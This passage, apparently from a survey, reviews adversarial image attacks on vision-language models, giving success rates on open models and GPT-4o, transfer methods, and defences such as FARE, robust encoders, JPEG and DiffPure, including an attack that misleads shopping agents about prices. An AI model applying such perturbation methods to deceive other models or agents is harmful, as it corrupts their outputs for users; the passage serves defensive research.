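In this formula, ε is the average limit, whereas in the other attacks it is the maximum. Zhang and colleagues give r = 0.2 as their default, but their main results match the run with r = 0.4. At that setting, every pixel can change by 3.2. If all the relevance were spread evenly over one fifth of the image, pixels there could change by 3.2 + 5 × 4.8 = 27.2.

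The next table gives success rates on six open models, with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate for GDA and VT-Attack. The lowest rate of any attack tested is a rough upper limit on the judge's errors.

| Victim | Encoder | Lowest rate, % | VT-Attack, % | GDA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.6 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 13.4 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
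| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own | 19.0 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 17.6 | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 17.4 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have the same encoder, yet GDA succeeds almost twice as often on OpenFlamingo, so the rest of the model matters too. BLIP-2 uses an encoder related to CLIP but is no easier to mislead than InternVL3. This result does not fit the order that Qian and Kang found.

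GDA succeeded on GPT-4o in only 16.6 percent of cases. With three CLIP surrogates and random changes to the input, its success rate rose to 80.0 percent, compared with 64.3 percent for VT-Attack under the same conditions. These general methods for improving transfer therefore added far more than using text did.

The ablation adds one part of GDA at a time.

| Version | LLaVA, % | Qwen2.5-VL, % | InternVL3, % |
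|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from the clean image | 39.0 | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| With a push away from the caption | 44.2 | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| With the noun-phrase term | 48.8 | 31.2 | 35.4 |
| With the uneven budget | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 |

Pushing away from the caption adds about 5 points on each model. The last two parts, which use text to choose where to perturb, together add 9 to 12.5 points. This is the most direct recent evidence that using text this way can help.

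Some of the gain from the uneven budget could come from allowing larger changes to some pixels. However, two of the older attacks levelled off at around 40 to 50 percent on LLaVA even at ε = 16, so a larger limit alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A better control would concentrate the same budget on a region chosen either without text or with a caption of a different photograph. Using a different photograph's caption would be useful because CLIP's caption embeddings share a large common part, so an unrelated caption might highlight many of the same patches.

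When a caption is used as a target, its mistakes matter, and the modality gap can make even a correct caption a poor target. Text used as a map only has to rank the regions of one image. Replacing GPT-4o's captions with BLIP-2's changed GDA's success on LLaVA from 55.4 to 55.3 percent, and adding verbs to the noun phrases lowered it to 54.3 percent. Captions used as targets can still add more in some attacks, as they did in O-Attack. But O-Attack is targeted, and Zhang and colleagues leave a targeted version of GDA to future work, so the two uses have not been compared directly.

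### Training an encoder to resist perturbations

Adversarial training, the defence that Mądry and colleagues studied, trains a model on attacked images. At each training step, the developer uses PGD to search for the perturbation that raises the model's loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, adapted this to CLIP with a method called FARE. Let φ₀ be the original image encoder, which stays fixed, and φ the new one, which starts as a copy. For each training image x, FARE changes the weights of φ to minimise

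max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,  over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The new encoder learns to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean image. Since δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, the objective also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original ones. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the connector or the language model.

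Schlarmann and colleagues prove that similarities to text also change little. If the original embedding has length L and the new one is a distance d away, the cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 2d/L. With L = 10 and d = 0.5, the change is at most 0.1.

FARE needs no labels or captions. Its training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, which distorted embeddings of other content.

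FARE lowers accuracy on clean images. In LLaVA-1.5, a FARE encoder trained with ε = 4 lowered the CIDEr score for COCO captions from 115.5 to 102.4. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5 to 68.3 percent. Accuracy fell further on questions about text in images, from 37.1 to 27.6 percent. Under a white-box attack at ε = 4, the caption score was 40.9 with FARE and 3.1 with ordinary CLIP. Training with ε = 2 reduced the clean caption score less, to 109.9, but gave less protection, with a score of 31.0 under the same attack.

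Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA with encoders already adversarially trained on web-scale image-text data. AdvXLCLIP-L had only this training, while the larger AdvXL-G was also adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table gives average CIDEr on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question sets. The attacks are white-box, with ε = 8.

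| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean, % | Questions, attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder and loses only about 4 points on captions and 3 on questions. AdvXL-G loses much more. The earlier *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) also found it weak at reading text, with 24.3 percent accuracy on questions about text in images, compared with 44.1 percent for CLIP. In the 2026 study, AdvXLCLIP-L reached 39.0 percent on such questions, compared with CLIP's 42.9. The extra training on ImageNet may therefore cause much of AdvXL-G's loss, since that training rewards recognising objects and rarely requires reading.

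Adversarial training of the connector and language model helps only if the image encoder is already robust. With ordinary CLIP, this training lowered the average captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack fell to zero. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9 to 30.2 percent.

### Transfer to and from robust encoders

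White-box scores don't measure how well an attack made on one model works on another, so Malik and colleagues built four versions of LLaVA with different encoders, attacked each one, and gave the resulting images to the others. The table shows COCO caption scores at ε = 8. A low score means the attack worked.

| Images from | CLIP victim | FARE victim | AdvXL-H victim | AdvXL-G victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
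| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Adversarial images made on CLIP hardly affect the robust victims, but those made on FARE cut the CLIP victim's score by almost two thirds. Adversarial training would explain this difference if it removes some of CLIP's faint, easily reversed patterns and keeps the sturdier ones. An attack on CLIP can then rely on patterns that FARE no longer responds to, while an attack on FARE has to use the sturdier patterns, which CLIP probably still responds to.

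Robustness alone does not make an encoder a good surrogate. Adversarial images made with the two AdvXL encoders, which did not start from CLIP's weights, lower the CLIP victim's score by only 13 to 15 points. All four versions of LLaVA use the same language model, and Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder largely determines whether an attack transfers.

The matrix also partly shows what happens when an attacker who expects a robust victim chooses a robust surrogate. Images made on AdvXL-H lower the FARE victim's score by 21 points, five times as much as images made on CLIP but far less than the 99 points that a white-box attack removes. However, each attack used a single surrogate and passed its gradients through the whole VLM, which may not be the best method for transfer.

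Malik and colleagues also ran a stronger transfer attack with five surrogates: three CLIP models, SigLIP and ConvNeXt-L. They used ε = 16, 50 steps and 100 images, and GPT-4 checked whether each description named the main object correctly. Accuracy was 10 to 12 percent higher when the victim used AdvXLCLIP-L or its larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, than with the closest robust alternatives. With so few images, chance could explain part of the gap. The surrogates appear to be ordinary encoders, so the attack was not adapted to robust victims. An ensemble of robust surrogates combined with random crops would be a harder test, which Malik and colleagues do not report.

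### Compression, noise and other changes to the input

An operator can also alter each image before passing it to the VLM, which does not require training the model. Zhang and colleagues tested four such defences on finished GDA images. Bit reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and NRP uses a trained network to remove perturbations. The other two, JPEG compression and DiffPure, are kinds of defence also tested against earlier attacks. The table gives GDA's success rates in percent.

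| Defence | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | BLIP-2 | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Bit reduction | 51.2 | 37.4 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 28.6 |
| JPEG | 34.2 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| NRP | 35.8 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 26.8 |
| DiffPure | 31.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 23.6 |

The remaining rates partly reflect the judge's errors. With the lowest rate on each victim as the baseline, DiffPure removes 61 to 65 percent of GDA's effect, and JPEG removes 46 to 65 percent. A lower baseline would reduce these shares. Zhang and colleagues computed the images without accounting for the defences, so an attacker who included compression in the optimisation might do better. They don't report how much each defence harms answers about clean images.

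Malik and colleagues studied random noise in more detail than Chain of Attack, which ran only a small test. They used white-box adversarial images, while Chain of Attack used transferred ones. With added noise, the ordinary CLIP version of LLaVA went from almost no correct answers under attack to a level comparable with robust models, and its performance on clean images hardly changed. The noise also raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71.

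In this test, the attacker could partly adapt to the defence by averaging the attack's loss over many noisy copies of the image, but did not know the exact noise the defender would add. The defence still helped, but Malik and colleagues say it does not hold against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Adding a warning to the prompt that the image might be adversarial made little difference unless the encoder was already robust.

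For the shopping agents, changes to the input and robust encoders both gave only partial protection. In the white-box setting, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 82 percent to 72 percent, blurring to 68 percent, and a robust CLIP encoder to 58 percent. Qian and Kang suggest that robust training is less effective here because the attack moves the image towards embeddings of real, cheap products. They do not say whether they recomputed the attack for each defence.

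A separate check of the price before the agent acts worked much better. It lowered the attack's success rate to 12 percent, but it also lowered the agent's accuracy on clean screenshots from 96 to 88 percent. Combining the check with a robust encoder lowered the success rate to 9 percent and clean accuracy to 87 percent.
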